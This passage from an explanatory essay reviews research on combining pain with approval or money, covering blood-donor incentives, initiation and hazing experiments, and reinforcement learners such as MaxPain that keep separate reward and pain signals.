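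Other offers of praise have been less successful. In large experiments with Italy's main blood donor association, Goette and Tripodi (2023) offered people recognition on social media or among their peers. In three studies, asking people to donate without offering recognition worked at least as well. A survey experiment with donors indicated that recognition backfires when people already regard the donor as a good citizen. Such a donor has less approval to gain from publicity and more to lose if accepting it makes her look vain.

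The difference may lie in whether donors have to respond to an offer of praise. Donors in the Italian town were honoured routinely, without having to sign up for a ceremony before giving blood. Ireland's blood service similarly thanks donors at public ceremonies after 50 or 100 donations, but it rejects financial incentives, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Comparing models*.

### Rewards that increase donations

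Most of the evidence from real donors goes against Titmuss. Since 1967, Italian law has entitled employees to a paid day off when they give blood. In *Motivating Altruism*, Lacetera and Macis (2008) used the complete donation records of about 3,000 people in an Italian town to follow the same people as they moved into and out of employment. They found that the day off led to about one extra donation a year. *Time for blood* (Lacetera and Macis, 2012) puts the increase at around 40 per cent.

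Employees were also especially likely to give on Fridays, when the day off makes a long weekend. If they had worried about looking greedy, they should have avoided Fridays. But a substantial share gave on Saturdays, when most of them were not working and so gained nothing from the law. Lacetera and Macis take this as a sign that some donors have other motives. Some Saturday donors may be turning down the reward on principle, but others may have too much work to take a day off.

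Lacetera, Macis and the economist Robert Slonim also ran large field trials in which rewards increased donations. Medical Xpress' *Economic incentives increase blood donation without negative consequences* (2013), a summary of their article in *Science*, concludes that the most relevant evidence shows positive effects. A trial that counts only donations at clinics offering rewards could exaggerate the benefit, because some donors may have switched from clinics that offered none. Still, trials with real donations are better evidence about the blood supply than the decisions of about 100 women in Gothenburg.

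Marginal Revolution's *Rewarding Altruism* (2011) describes a gift card trial that found no decline in blood quality, Titmuss's other worry. But donors who received a surprise gift card after giving were less likely to give again.

That result is hard to reconcile with the Rescorla-Wagner rule from the first section. A donor who expects a biscuit and gets a gift card has a positive prediction error, so she should value giving more and be more likely to return. The blog suggests that donors may have felt the gift undermined their good intentions. Or they may have learned to expect a card and decided to wait until the blood bank offered one again. If so, the surprise made giving without a card less attractive by comparison, and a reward of fixed size would no longer always have the same value.

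The most recent evidence comes from China, where a policy gives some regular donors benefits such as free bus travel and hospital outpatient consultations. HealthDay's *China's Honor Model Incentives Tied to Increase in Blood Donations* (2026) reports on a study of 26 provinces between 2012 and 2018. Donations were 3.55 per cent higher by the end of the policy's second year and 7.70 per cent higher by the end of its fifth. The BMJ Group's *Findings from China show promise and could be applied in other countries* reports that the policy did not compromise blood safety.

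A benefit for frequent donors combines a material reward with a mark of honour, so the Chinese results can't show whether people wanted the reward or the honour. But such a benefit should create less doubt about donors' motives than cash for a first donation, because hardly anyone would give blood repeatedly just to save on bus fares.

If Bénabou and Tirole's model is right, payment is most likely to reduce donations when it is small, when onlookers know about it, and when donors care a lot about approval they haven't yet won. The women in Gothenburg fit this description fairly well, since they were new donors deciding in front of classmates for $7. The Italian employees fit it less well, because a day's leave is worth much more and many of them had given blood before, so their neighbours had other evidence of their generosity. Public praise should work best when it recognises a long record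 of giving and donors don't have to ask for it.

This model may be too convenient, because it can explain both increases and decreases in donations and is therefore hard to refute. The size of the payment can't be the whole explanation either. Lacetera and Macis cite a large Swiss experiment in which lottery tickets raised turnout at blood drives, although a lottery ticket is hardly worth more than 50 kronor.

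A better test would keep the payment the same and vary only whether onlookers know about it. If the payment is secret, the donor in the example should keep all 5 units of approval, and her total should rise to −4 + 2 + 5 = +3. If secret payments still deter people from donating, then either the payment weakens their inner motivation or they care about how generous they look to themselves.

### Taking another person's pain

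*Altruistic decisions are influenced by the allocation of monetary incentives* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2019) tested payment in a South Korean laboratory game, where the researchers could control the pain more closely. Forty people each met a woman who was about to receive 12 painful pinpricks. She was actually working for the researchers. Participants chose to take 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 of the pinpricks for her, and then felt that number on their own forearm.

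Without payment, participants took 5.5 pinpricks on average. When they received a flat $2 regardless of how many they took, the average was 5.2, which was not significantly different. When they received 25 cents per pinprick, it was 9.8.

The simple sum explains all three results. A flat $2 adds the same amount to every option, so it shouldn't change which one is best. Payment per pinprick makes larger numbers more attractive, and the later pinpricks also earned more money per point of pain. In practice trials, participants rated the pain of 3 pinpricks at 32 out of 100 and the pain of 12 at only 51. The first 3 pinpricks therefore earned 75 cents for 32 points of pain, while the next 9 earned $2.25 for another 19 points.

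The game is a poor test of crowding out, though. The flat payment didn't depend on helping, so accepting it was not evidence of a participant's motives. The researchers also introduced the task as a study of how people exchange pain for money, which probably made the exchange seem normal.

Participants who took fewer pinpricks without payment responded more when they were paid per pinprick. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that money has a stronger effect on less altruistic people. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, because someone who already takes all 12 pinpricks without payment can't take more for money.

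Lee and colleagues also tried to make participants feel watched by showing a picture of a pair of eyes above the options on some trials and a scrambled version on others. The eyes made no difference. The researchers suspect that participants got used to the picture, but it may never have made them feel watched. The picture offered no real approval, and an experimenter was already giving participants the pinpricks and knew how many they had chosen, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of real approval.

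### Measuring generosity in public

If people endure more when others are watching, an experiment done in public will overestimate how much they would endure for the cause alone. *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2024) shows that the size of this error depends on how the experimenter asks the question.

One method is to make a single offer that the person accepts or refuses. Another is to ask for the highest cost they would accept, draw a cost at random, and carry out the deal only if the drawn cost is within their limit. If the person doesn't care about their image, the two methods should give the same result.

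Suppose a man would privately accept up to 6 pinpricks to send a donation to a charity, and more generous people would accept up to 12. If an experimenter asks him directly to take 12, agreeing means taking 6 more than he thinks the donation is worth. Now suppose the experimenter instead asks for his limit, draws a number from 1 to 12, and gives him that many pinpricks in exchange for the donation only if the number is within his limit. If he claims a limit of 12, half the time the number will be 6 or lower, which he would have accepted anyway. Averaged over all the draws, the claim leaves him worse off than stating his true limit by the equivalent of only 1.75 pinpricks.

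If looking as generous as the others is worth 3 to him, he will therefore refuse a direct request for 12 but state a limit of 12. If it is worth only 1.5, the bias goes the other way. He will agree to a direct request for 7, because 7 is only 1 more than the donation is worth to him. But he would have to state a limit of 12 to match the generous people, so he gives his honest limit of 6.

Bénabou and colleagues tested this prediction with about 700 people, who could either direct €350 to treating tuberculosis patients in India or take money for themselves. The table shows the share who gave up €100 for the donation.

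| | Single offer | List of prices |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous choice | 59% | 48% |
| Choice that others would observe and judge | 63% | 72% |

Observation raised the share by 4 percentage points with the single offer and by 24 with the list. The model predicts this reversal between the two methods, but Bénabou and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept because the results were significant only at the 6 to 7 per cent level. The two methods gave similar results when another 366 people chose between money and a university voucher, a choice that is no evidence of their morals.

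An experimenter who wants to know how many pinpricks a person would accept for a friend's approval could therefore get a very different answer by asking for the person's limit than by offering a single number to accept or refuse. Asking in private would remove most of the bias, but the friend would not be there to approve.

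## Painful initiations, and pain taken for a partner

Someone who suffers to join a group usually stays among the people whose approval she wanted, whereas a blood donor can leave once the needle is out. If the suffering makes her think more highly of the group, its approval becomes worth more to her. She may also mind the pain less because she had a good reason to accept it. In either case, one reward changes the size of the other, which violates both independence and fixed size.

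Suppose a student is deciding whether to undergo a painful initiation. Beforehand, the pain counts for −6 and the members' approval for +5, a total of −1. If she goes through with it, the pain counts for only −4 and the approval for +7, a total of +3. By the simple sum, she should refuse if she uses the first pair of numbers and join if she uses the second.

This section covers changes in the person who suffers, after she has made her choice. In the shock experiments, by contrast, the prospect of pain made people respond less to money while they were choosing, and at Thaipusam the pain affected what onlookers thought.

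### An embarrassing entrance test

The classic experiment on initiations used embarrassment rather than pain. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills recruited 63 college women for discussions about the psychology of sex and randomly assigned 21 to each of three conditions. Women in the severe condition had to read 12 obscene words and two vivid sex scenes aloud to the male experimenter before joining the group. Women in the mild condition read five tamer words, such as "virgin" and "petting". The rest joined without a test.

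Each woman then put on headphones and listened to what she thought was her new group talking in other rooms. It was actually a recording about the sexual behaviour of lower animals, in which three students mumbled, contradicted themselves and left sentences unfinished. Aronson and Mills had made the recording as dull as they could. Afterwards the women rated the discussion and the members on 17 scales, most of which ran from 0 to 15.

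| Average sum of ratings | No test | Mild test | Severe test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion (9 scales) | 80.2 | 81.8 | 97.6 |
| Members (8 scales) | 89.9 | 89.3 | 97.7 |
| Published total | 166.7 | 171.1 | 195.3 |

The severe test raised the total by 24 points over the mild one, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 3 to 45, so the effect could be large or barely noticeable. The published figures for the women who took no test contain an error, because the two parts add up to 170.1 and not to the published total, but the severe group scored well above them whichever figure is right.

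Random assignment is the experiment's main strength. In ordinary life, the people who put up with a severe initiation are probably the ones who most wanted to join, so they would like their club more even if the suffering changed nothing.

Aronson and Mills explain the result with cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory that people feel uncomfortable when two of their beliefs clash and change one to reduce the discomfort. A woman who has embarrassed herself to join a boring group can decide that the test wasn't so bad or that the group isn't so boring. Women who took the mild test had little to justify, but Aronson and Mills think the severe test was too unpleasant to play down, so the women who took it raised their opinion of the group instead.

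The ratings of the members matter most here because people presumably care more about the approval of those they think well of. These ratings were only 8.4 points higher after the severe initiation than after the mild one. That difference was about half as large as the one for the discussion ratings, and it was not significant at the 5 per cent level. Aronson and Mills suggest that the women had less reason to change their view of the members because it was the discussion that had disappointed them. Alternatively, the women in the other conditions may have been too polite to criticise fellow students. Either way, the evidence that suffering makes people value a group's approval more is weaker than the overall result.

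The women may also not have been as bored as the theory requires. Even those who took no test gave the discussion about 9 points per scale, above the midpoint. If those ratings were sincere, the women in the severe condition had less to justify than Aronson and Mills intended.

### Relief, contrast and demanding groups

Something other than dissonance might explain the higher ratings. The British Psychological Society's *The initiation ceremony experiments* discusses two rival explanations, relief and contrast. A woman who has just finished an embarrassing test may be so relieved that she likes whatever comes next, or a dull discussion may seem pleasant compared with reading obscenities to a stranger. The sex scenes could also have made the women more interested in the topic.

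Gerard and Mathewson (1966), in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group*, tried to rule out such explanations. They replaced the reading with electric shocks, which are painful and unrelated to the group's discussion. Some women received the shocks as an entrance test for the group. Others received them in what they believed was a separate experiment, and then also heard the discussion.

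Stronger shocks made women like the group more only when the shocks were required to join it. If relief or contrast explained the effect, stronger shocks should have improved the ratings in both cases, because the same discussion followed the same pain. The result therefore favours dissonance and extends the finding from embarrassment to physical pain.

A more sensible reason to think well of a group after a hard entrance test is that demanding groups are often good ones. An applicant who knows little about a college can reasonably take a difficult exam as a promising sign. Gerard and Mathewson's comparison doesn't rule out this inference, since only the women who took the shocks as an entrance test had any reason to connect them with the group. Aronson and Mills did more to prevent it, by making the test poor evidence of the group's quality. Their experimenter told the women that he had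 only recently introduced the test, to screen out people too shy for his research, and that the other members had joined without it.

The simple sum can accommodate the inference about demanding groups more easily than it can accommodate dissonance. If the student on the verge of her initiation has underestimated the group, its approval was always going to be worth 7 to her, and the entrance test corrects her estimate. The assumption that approval has a fixed size fails only if the suffering makes the same approval more rewarding. A rating of how interesting a group is can't distinguish these two cases.

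Later experiments have given less support to the original result. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, put 70 people through a severe or a mild initiation and gave about half a reward just for completing it. Dissonance theory predicts that severity will have a weaker effect on the rewarded people, because they have another reason for putting up with the initiation. Severity and reward did interact, but the severe initiation did not make people identify more strongly with the group. In Hautaluoma and Spungin's *Effects of Initiation Severity and Interest on Group Attitudes* (1974), the initiation had almost no effect on women's interest in staying with the group.

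Kamau's failure to replicate is only moderately strong evidence against dissonance. If the effect appears only in people without a reward, the relevant comparison involves about 35 people, split evenly between the two initiations. An experiment of that size would detect an effect as large as Aronson and Mills's only just over half the time. Identifying with a group is also more serious than rating a discussion highly.

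### Ten weeks in a fraternity

Fraternities, the social clubs of American male students, are a better place to study how initiations affect people who will live with the group. Many haze their recruits, putting them through ordeals that seem irrelevant to membership, such as paddling, exhausting exercise or heavy drinking. Members commonly say this brings recruits together.

In *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?*, Cimino and Thomas (2022) followed six sets of recruits through the induction of one unnamed fraternity. According to Kent State University's *Groundbreaking Study of Fraternity Hazing Co-Authored by Kent State Researcher*, the induction lasted about ten weeks, and recruits filled in an anonymous survey at five points. They rated how harsh the induction was, how much fun it was, and how close they felt to the group. The researchers measured solidarity in seven ways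 so that critics couldn't easily say they had picked the wrong kind.

Recruits grew closer to one another and to the fraternity, but the harshness of the initiation seemed to contribute little. Cimino says in The Daily Texan's *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities* (2022) that severity had slight positive links with solidarity, but that these were "dwarfed" by the link between fun and solidarity.

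The study didn't randomly assign recruits to harsh or gentle treatment, and fun may result from solidarity as well as cause it, since people enjoy parties more with friends. The study also compared harsher with milder experiences inside a fraternity that hazes, so it can't show how close the recruits would have become without hazing.

A better objection in defense of dissonance is that recruits can reduce their discomfort by deciding that the hazing wasn't so bad. They would then report little harshness even if they had suffered as much as anyone, which could hide a real effect of suffering on solidarity. But the ratings may also be biased in the other direction. Hautaluoma and Spungin found that the people who most wanted to join at the start perceived the initiation as most severe. Keen recruits would then report both more harshness and more solidarity, even if the harshness had no effect.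 A record of what each recruit underwent, such as the hours of exercise, would help to separate the two biases.

At best, the laboratory experiments show that an ordeal can improve people's opinion of strangers a few minutes later. The fraternity study is more relevant to whether the student's +5 will become +7 after weeks with real members, and it suggests that the pain itself adds little, if anything. Cimino cautions that it is one study and needs replication.

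Hazing could also produce a devoted group without changing how much anyone values membership, because, as Cimino suggests, it may drive away less committed recruits. Suppose four recruits value membership at 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the pain of the ordeal is 6 for each of them on the same scale. The first two quit, and the group's average rises from 6 to 8. Somebody who interviewed only the remaining members might conclude that suffering had made them more loyal, although no recruit's valuation changed and subtracting the pain from the value of membership predicted who would leave.

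Cimino and Thomas (2026), in *Are Hazing Rituals Fungible?*, say that there is still minimal rigorous evidence for any of the main theories of hazing, including the solidarity theory. They propose that hazers design an ordeal by estimating how unpleasant each activity will be, roughly adding up the pain, exhaustion and humiliation, and stopping when the total seems high enough. If so, a hazer should be willing to swap one ordeal for another that is about equally unpleasant.

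The surveys asked 275 members of three other fraternities about hypothetical ordeals. The results provide some support for the model, but members' responses varied. If the model is right, hazers use something close to a weighted sum to plan the ordeal, though the experience itself may not follow one.

### Taking a partner's pain

The student's total also improves because the pain counts for less than she expected. The most direct evidence for such a change comes from people who suffer to help someone else. In *Transforming Pain With Prosocial Meaning*, López-Solà, Koban and Wager (2018) scanned 29 women during a baseline series of painful stimuli and during extra pain they accepted so that their boyfriends or husbands would receive less. The women chose how much extra to take. *The influence of social signals on the self-experience of pain* (Sharvit and Schweinhardt, 2022), a review of brain-imaging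 studies, puts the range at 25 to 75 per cent of the partner's share, so apparently nobody could refuse altogether.

Pain was less unpleasant when the women took it for their partners (p = 0.016), but no less intense. The average drop in unpleasantness was about half the standard deviation of the women's individual changes, which is a moderate effect. The drop was larger among women who were willing to take more of their partner's pain.

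The intensity of pain can vary separately from its unpleasantness, much as a trumpet's loudness can vary separately from how annoying it is. A parent may hear their own child practising as loudly as the neighbours do but mind it less. The negative reward in the simple sum corresponds more closely to unpleasantness, so a drop in unpleasantness alone is enough to cast doubt on independence.

The brain scans mostly fit this distinction. Activity rose in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which tracked the value of both faces and money in Lin's slot-machine game, and it rose more in women who were more willing to help. Activity fell in the left anterior insula, which usually responds to pain. But the neurologic pain signature, a pattern of brain activity that researchers use as an index of physical pain, did not change on average. It did fall in women who reported a larger increase in positive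 thoughts, so sensing pain and evaluating it are not completely separate.

A partner's company seems to work somewhat differently. In another experiment from the same review, 30 women held either their partner's hand or a rubber ball during pain. Holding the hand lowered both their pain ratings and the signature, but the women whose signature fell most were not the ones whose ratings fell most.

A simpler explanation for López-Solà and colleagues' result is that helping felt good. The women reported more pleasant feelings when they took their partner's pain, and relative to how much individuals varied, this increase was about twice as large as the drop in unpleasantness. Perhaps the pain still counted for −6 and the pleasure of helping added 2. A woman asked how unpleasant the experience was might well then give an answer that corresponds to −4. This is consistent with the simple sum, because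 the pain counts for as much as before and the analyst has only left out a reward.

The women may also have minded the pain less because they had chosen it, whereas the baseline series involved no decision. Or they may have reported what they thought a loving partner should feel. This second possibility is a serious concern but not a decisive one. Women who only wanted to seem devoted could have lowered their intensity ratings too, and reduced activity in brain regions that process pain and negative emotion statistically accounted for part of the drop in unpleasantness. To test the role of choice, an experimenter could let the same women take extra pain for money. If the unpleasantness fell by as much, the drop would not be due to helping a partner.

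An experiment on charity provides a partial check. Sharvit and Schweinhardt report that Wang and colleagues gave 32 people shocks after they had either decided whether to donate money to an orphan or completed a simple visual task. The donation decisions lowered pain ratings and reduced activity in several brain areas that respond to pain. IASP, the international association of pain researchers, says that the visual task also required people to decide whether two figures had the same shape, and that people chose to donate in most trials. So making a decision does not by itself explain the relief.

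However, the shocks did not help the orphans, so a good deed can apparently make pain more bearable even when people don't believe their pain is useful. The good deed may simply have improved their mood.

All of these people were helping someone, which is a different motive from wanting approval. A woman could take pain for her partner without his ever finding out. A study by Fauchon and colleagues in the same review comes closer to approval. In it, 30 people listened to comments about their attitude to pain. Empathetic comments reduced their pain compared with neutral ones, while unempathetic comments made no difference. Empathy isn't praise, but if cheers have a similar effect, the friends on the jetty can make the cold less unpleasant as well as give the woman a reason to jump.

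### Choosing with and without foresight

What the student does about her initiation depends on which of these changes she foresees.

| What she foresees | Pain | Approval | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −6 | +5 | −1 | Refuse |
| Both changes | −4 | +7 | +3 | Join |
| Approval will grow, and the pain will shrink only in memory | −6 | +7 | +1 | Join |

A student who foresees both changes and a student who foresees neither can follow the same rule, adding pain to approval at constant weights and aiming for the reward they expect to receive. If one joins and the other refuses, an observer might wrongly conclude that the one who joined cared more about approval or was tougher.

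If q is the probability that both changes will happen, her expected total is −1 + 4q, so she should join whenever q is above 1/4.

The last row of the table matters because dissonance can change how the student remembers the pain. If she endures the full −6 and only later persuades herself that it was a −4, she has still suffered the −6. An agent that maximises reward should count the pain as it was felt at the time. The student's later judgement of whether the initiation was worth it will be too favourable, because it relies on the remembered −4.

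Learning to foresee the changes is difficult because it takes repeated experience, and most people join a fraternity only once. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a student who expects −1 and receives +3 has a prediction error of +4. With a learning rate of one tenth, her estimate rises only to −0.6 after one initiation and would not become positive until the third.

So recruits have to rely on what members tell them. The recruits who quit are no longer around to ask, and if dissonance theory is right, members sincerely overrate both the group and the bargain. This may not matter to a recruit who only wants reward. If members have talked themselves into valuing one another's approval at 7, and she will do the same, then it will be worth 7 to her for as long as the belief lasts.

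But dissonance might not work on someone who expects it. The discomfort comes from having suffered for something that didn't seem worth the suffering. A student who expects a total of +3 already thinks the approval is worth the pain, so she has little to justify afterwards, and the approval may stay at 5. If the pain doesn't shrink either, she ends up with the −1 she would have predicted if she hadn't expected dissonance to help. An experimenter could test this by telling some recruits about Aronson and Mills's result before their own entrance test.

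## Artificial learners with a separate signal for pain

People can weigh pain against approval without knowing how they do it, but anyone who builds an artificial learner has to choose a rule for combining the two. Running the learner thousands of times can then show what follows from each rule, though not how people weigh pain. Most of these learners trade pain against reaching a goal rather than against approval, but the same rules would work for approval.

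### A single reward

In the usual design, the programmer adds everything up before the learner receives it. A robot that hits a wall (−6) as it reaches its goal (+9) gets a reward of +3, which it can't distinguish from a painless outcome worth +3. It then learns the value of each action with Q-learning, which extends the Rescorla-Wagner rule to chains of actions by replacing the reward in the rule with this target:

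target = reward + discount × value of the best next action

The discount is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

*Exploration Through Introspection* (*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, 2026) describes a learner whose reward is a weighted sum of an objective reward, a term for its expectations and a term for comparison, minus a weight times pain. The pain term is the learner's estimate of the probability that it is in pain, based on a series of harmful and harmless observations. This formula resembles the simple sum, but the terms for expectations and comparison can make the same outcome count for more or less depending on what came before, even though the learner has only a single reward.

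### How MaxPain works

Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, proposed an algorithm called MaxPain that learns about reward and pain in separate modules. One module learns the best that could follow from each action, and the other learns the worst:

best-case target = positive reward + discount × highest best-case value among the next actions

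worst-case target = negative reward + discount × lowest worst-case value among the next actions

When it acts, the learner scales the two predictions and combines them. In simplified form, with a mixing weight m between 0 and 1, it prefers the action with the highest score:

score = m × best-case value + (1 − m) × worst-case value

Suppose a robot can reach a goal worth +9 in two steps along the icy edge of a jetty, or in three steps behind a railing. On the edge, a wrong second step sends it into the water, for a reward of −10. With a discount of 0.9, a trained Q-learner values the edge at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the railing at 0.81 × 9 = 7.29, so it takes the edge. The −10 doesn't lower the edge's value because Q-learning calculates that value as if the robot will make the right second step.

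MaxPain gives the edge a worst-case value of 0.9 × −10 = −9. With m at one half, the edge scores −0.45 and the railing 3.65, so the robot goes behind the railing. This is sensible early in training, when the robot tries many actions at random and would often fall in. But a skilled robot that never slips is no safer behind the railing, and it loses a tenth of the goal's value by going that way.

MaxPain still uses a weighted sum when it acts, but the pain in that sum is the worst the robot could bring on itself, rather than the expected pain.

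### Results in mazes

Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world, a simple maze of squares, and in a delayed version of the mountain car problem, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They report that MaxPain substantially improved early exploration and learning, and made behaviour much safer.

Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, showed what the pain module learns in a 9 × 9 maze where the only signal was −0.1 for hitting a wall. With a discount of 0.9, the worst-case rule gave squares beside a wall a value of −1, because an agent that kept hitting the wall forever would collect −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 and so on, which adds up to −1. Squares one step further away were worth −0.9, and the safest squares −0.81. The usual best-case rule gave every square a value of 0, because an agent can avoid the walls from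 any square.

The worst-case values therefore let the agent detect danger several steps ahead. In a single run of trial-and-error learning, an agent that used them to avoid pain soon found two safe spots and stayed there for a long time. This behavior works well in a maze with no reward for reaching the goal but poorly in almost any other setting, so MaxPain also needs the module for reward.

Wang and Uchibe then ran a simulated wheeled robot through three mazes, where it received +5 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for a collision. In a follow-up, *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026), they compared several learners in the same kind of maze. A standard single-reward learner took the longest routes and collided most often. A version of MaxPain with softened best-case and worst-case rules took efficient routes, but its collision rate varied a lot in the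 hardest maze.

The 2026 paper also introduces a learner whose modules influence each other. Training penalizes each module for straying too far from a policy based on the other module's predictions, so the risk of pain affects how the learner values routes to the goal. The interactive model of choices between shocks and money similarly lets pain change the value of a reward. The coupled learner was slightly slower at first, but its collision rate was more stable and its routes were still competitive.

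These results are averages over five runs. Wang and Uchibe chose the coupled learner's settings by trying several and keeping the best. In their earlier paper, they say the ranking of the methods was sensitive to such settings.

More fundamentally, MaxPain differs from the standard learner in two ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a separate pain signal. MaxPain also drops the assumption that the agent will always act well later. A single-reward learner can drop that assumption too, by averaging over its next actions instead of taking the best. It then values the icy edge at 0.9 × (9 − 10)/2 = −0.45 and goes behind the railing. Wang and Uchibe included a learner of this kind, which had far fewer collisions than the standard one but took longer routes than the learners with two modules. So a separate pain signal probably helps the robot find efficient routes, but a learner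 can get much of the safety without one.

In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter gave a robot's neural network an extra input for pain. This reduced the robot's errors, its pain and the number of movements it needed, whereas the usual way of coding punishment may have made all three worse. The extra input carried information about pain without changing the reward, so some of the benefit of a separate signal may come from the information alone.

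### Separate learning in people

If people also learn about reward and punishment separately, a model with two systems should predict their choices better than a model with one. Sands, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in a preprint, *Valence-partitioned learning signals drive choice behavior and phenomenal subjective experience in humans*, with 47 people who learned to win money and avoid losing it. In valence-partitioned learning, one system learns only from gains and the other only from losses, and the brain can combine their predictions or use them separately. Sands and colleagues report that the two-system model explained choices better than the traditional single-reward model.

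One argument against a single reward is that it cancels out good and bad outcomes that occur together. A plant may be nutritious or toxic, and an animal that stores only the net result can't tell whether to expect the benefit or the harm next time.

Yet two systems can produce exactly the same choices as one. In the first section's example, a woman jumped into cold water three times. The pain was −6 each time, and her friends cheered (+9) only for the first two jumps. The table shows her estimates if she learns about approval and pain separately, with a learning rate of one tenth for both. It also shows her total if she learns about pain twice as fast.

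| After jump | Approval | Pain | Total | Total with faster learning about pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 1.71 | −1.14 | 0.57 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 1.54 | −1.63 | −0.09 | −1.39 |

With equal learning rates, the total matches the single-reward learner's after every jump. With faster learning about pain, the total is negative after the first jump, so a woman who always chose the option with the higher estimate would never jump again. If she did keep jumping, both totals would approach 1.2.

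People seem to learn faster when avoiding pain than when winning money. In *The Neural Correlates of Individual Differences in Reinforcement Learning during Pain Avoidance* (Le, Oba and colleagues, 2024), 82 people learned when to press a button to win $1 or avoid an electric shock. Their learning rate was higher for avoiding shocks, although winning a dollar had a larger subjective impact on them. The difference in impact may be partly an artefact, because a real shock accompanied the picture of a shock only half the time. Each trial involved either money or a shock, so the experiment doesn't show how people combine the two.

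Different learning rates don't prove that there are two systems, since one system could use a higher rate for some outcomes. A model with separate settings for good and bad outcomes also has more ways to fit the same choices. *A Story of Two Streams* (2019) uses this flexibility in an algorithm called Split-Q learning, adjusting the settings to imitate the biases of various psychiatric and neurological disorders. Split-Q outperformed an ordinary Q-learner in several artificial tasks, so an unbiased learner may not always be the best one.

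Separate estimates help most clearly when circumstances change. Suppose the woman has learned that approval is worth 7.2 on average and the cold −6, and then buys a wetsuit that halves the pain. She can immediately work out that jumping is now worth 7.2 − 3 = 4.2. A learner that stored only the total of 1.2 would have to jump again to find this out.

### An ordeal that no weight selects

Keeping pain and approval separate also allows an agent to combine them in ways that a weighted sum can't reproduce. Suppose a recruit can stay out of an initiation, take a milder version or go through the full ordeal. Written as (pain, approval), her options are:

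- stay out: (0, 0)
- middle: (−5, 4)
- full ordeal: (−8, 10)

If pain has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of w, the middle option is worth 4w − 5 and the full ordeal is worth 10w − 8. The middle option beats staying out only if w is above 1.25, and it beats the full ordeal only if w is below 0.5. No value of w meets both conditions, so the middle option is never the best of the three.

| Weight of approval | Stay out | Middle | Full ordeal |
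|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | −3.4 | −4.0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

As a recruit gives approval more weight, she switches directly from staying out to the full ordeal when that weight reaches 0.8. She never chooses the middle option because tossing a coin between the other two would give her an expected pain of −4 and an expected approval of 5, which is better on both counts.

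But she would feel the actual outcome rather than the average, and half the time the coin would give her a pain of −8. She may have a good reason to avoid that, such as a bad heart. The rule "most approval with pain no worse than −6" rules out the full ordeal and selects the middle option.

This refutes constant weights but not maximisation. Suppose an option's value equals its approval if the pain is no worse than −6, and −100 otherwise. The three options are then worth 0, 4 and −100, so an agent that maximises value chooses the middle one. A smooth curve can have the same effect. If a pain of size x lowers an option's value by x³/50, the middle option is worth 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 and the full ordeal 10 − 10.24 = −0.24. The price of shocks in Slimani and colleagues' experiments rose with roughly the square of their intensity. A squared penalty also makes the middle option best, but only if its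 weight is between about 0.154 and 0.16.

An agent with separate modules may still not choose the middle option. In the robot mazes, Wang and Uchibe gave control to whichever module predicted the larger amount. Here the largest approval is 10 and the worst pain is 8, so the reward module would have control and the agent would choose the full ordeal. If the worst pain were 11, the pain module would have control and the agent would stay out. Wang and Uchibe also describe a learner that mixes the two modules' choice probabilities. With these numbers, it would choose the middle option less than a third of the time whatever its settings, because neither module gives that option its highest probability.

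The computer scientist Mark Humphrys describes a rule that does compromise, called "Minimize the Worst Unhappiness". It compares how much each module loses by not getting its favourite option, and chooses the option whose largest loss is smallest. If the agent stays out, the approval module loses 10. If it goes through the full ordeal, the pain module loses 8. With the middle option, the pain module loses 5 and the approval module loses 6. The rule selects the middle option because its largest loss, 6, is the smallest of the three.

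This rule departs further from the simple sum than a limit on pain does. Suppose the fraternity adds an extreme ordeal at (−20, 14). The approval module now loses 10 if the recruit takes the middle option and only 4 if she takes the full ordeal, so the rule switches to the full ordeal, where the biggest loss is still 8. The recruit never takes the extreme option, but adding it changes her choice between the other two, which couldn't happen if each option had a fixed value. People may be somewhat like this, since volunteers in the shock experiments demanded more money for the same pain when the range of offers was wider.

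### The dispute over a single reward

Researchers disagree about whether a single reward is enough for an intelligent agent. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues argue that maximising reward could produce all the abilities that people associate with intelligence. They say a single reward can represent attitudes to risk and weighted combinations of goals. Their claim leaves open whether a trained agent aims at reward.

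Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), where "scalar" means a single number. They argue that single-number rewards can't account for some aspects of biological and artificial intelligence, and that designers should explicitly give agents several rewards. They add that even where a single reward produces intelligent behaviour, it carries too high a risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

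The recruit's options support part of each position. Silver and colleagues can point out that a penalty of −100 makes a single-reward learner choose the middle. But someone has to know the limit of −6 before training and write it into the reward. If the recruit's doctor later lowers the limit to −4, a learner that kept pain and approval separate could rule out the middle, while a learner that stored only totals would need a new reward and more training.

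In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues prove that an agent's preferences can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single reward exactly when those preferences meet five conditions. Two of these are that the agent can compare any two prospects and that its preferences don't go round in circles. The other three are easier to understand through examples of limits on pain that violate them.

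One condition for maximising an expected reward rules out absolute prohibitions. If the recruit prefers the middle option to staying out, and staying out to the full ordeal, she must accept some risk that the middle option will turn into the full ordeal. With a penalty of −100, she accepts a risk of up to 4/104, or about 3.8 per cent. A larger penalty lowers this limit, but no finite penalty brings it to zero, so a recruit who refuses even the smallest risk isn't maximising an expected reward.

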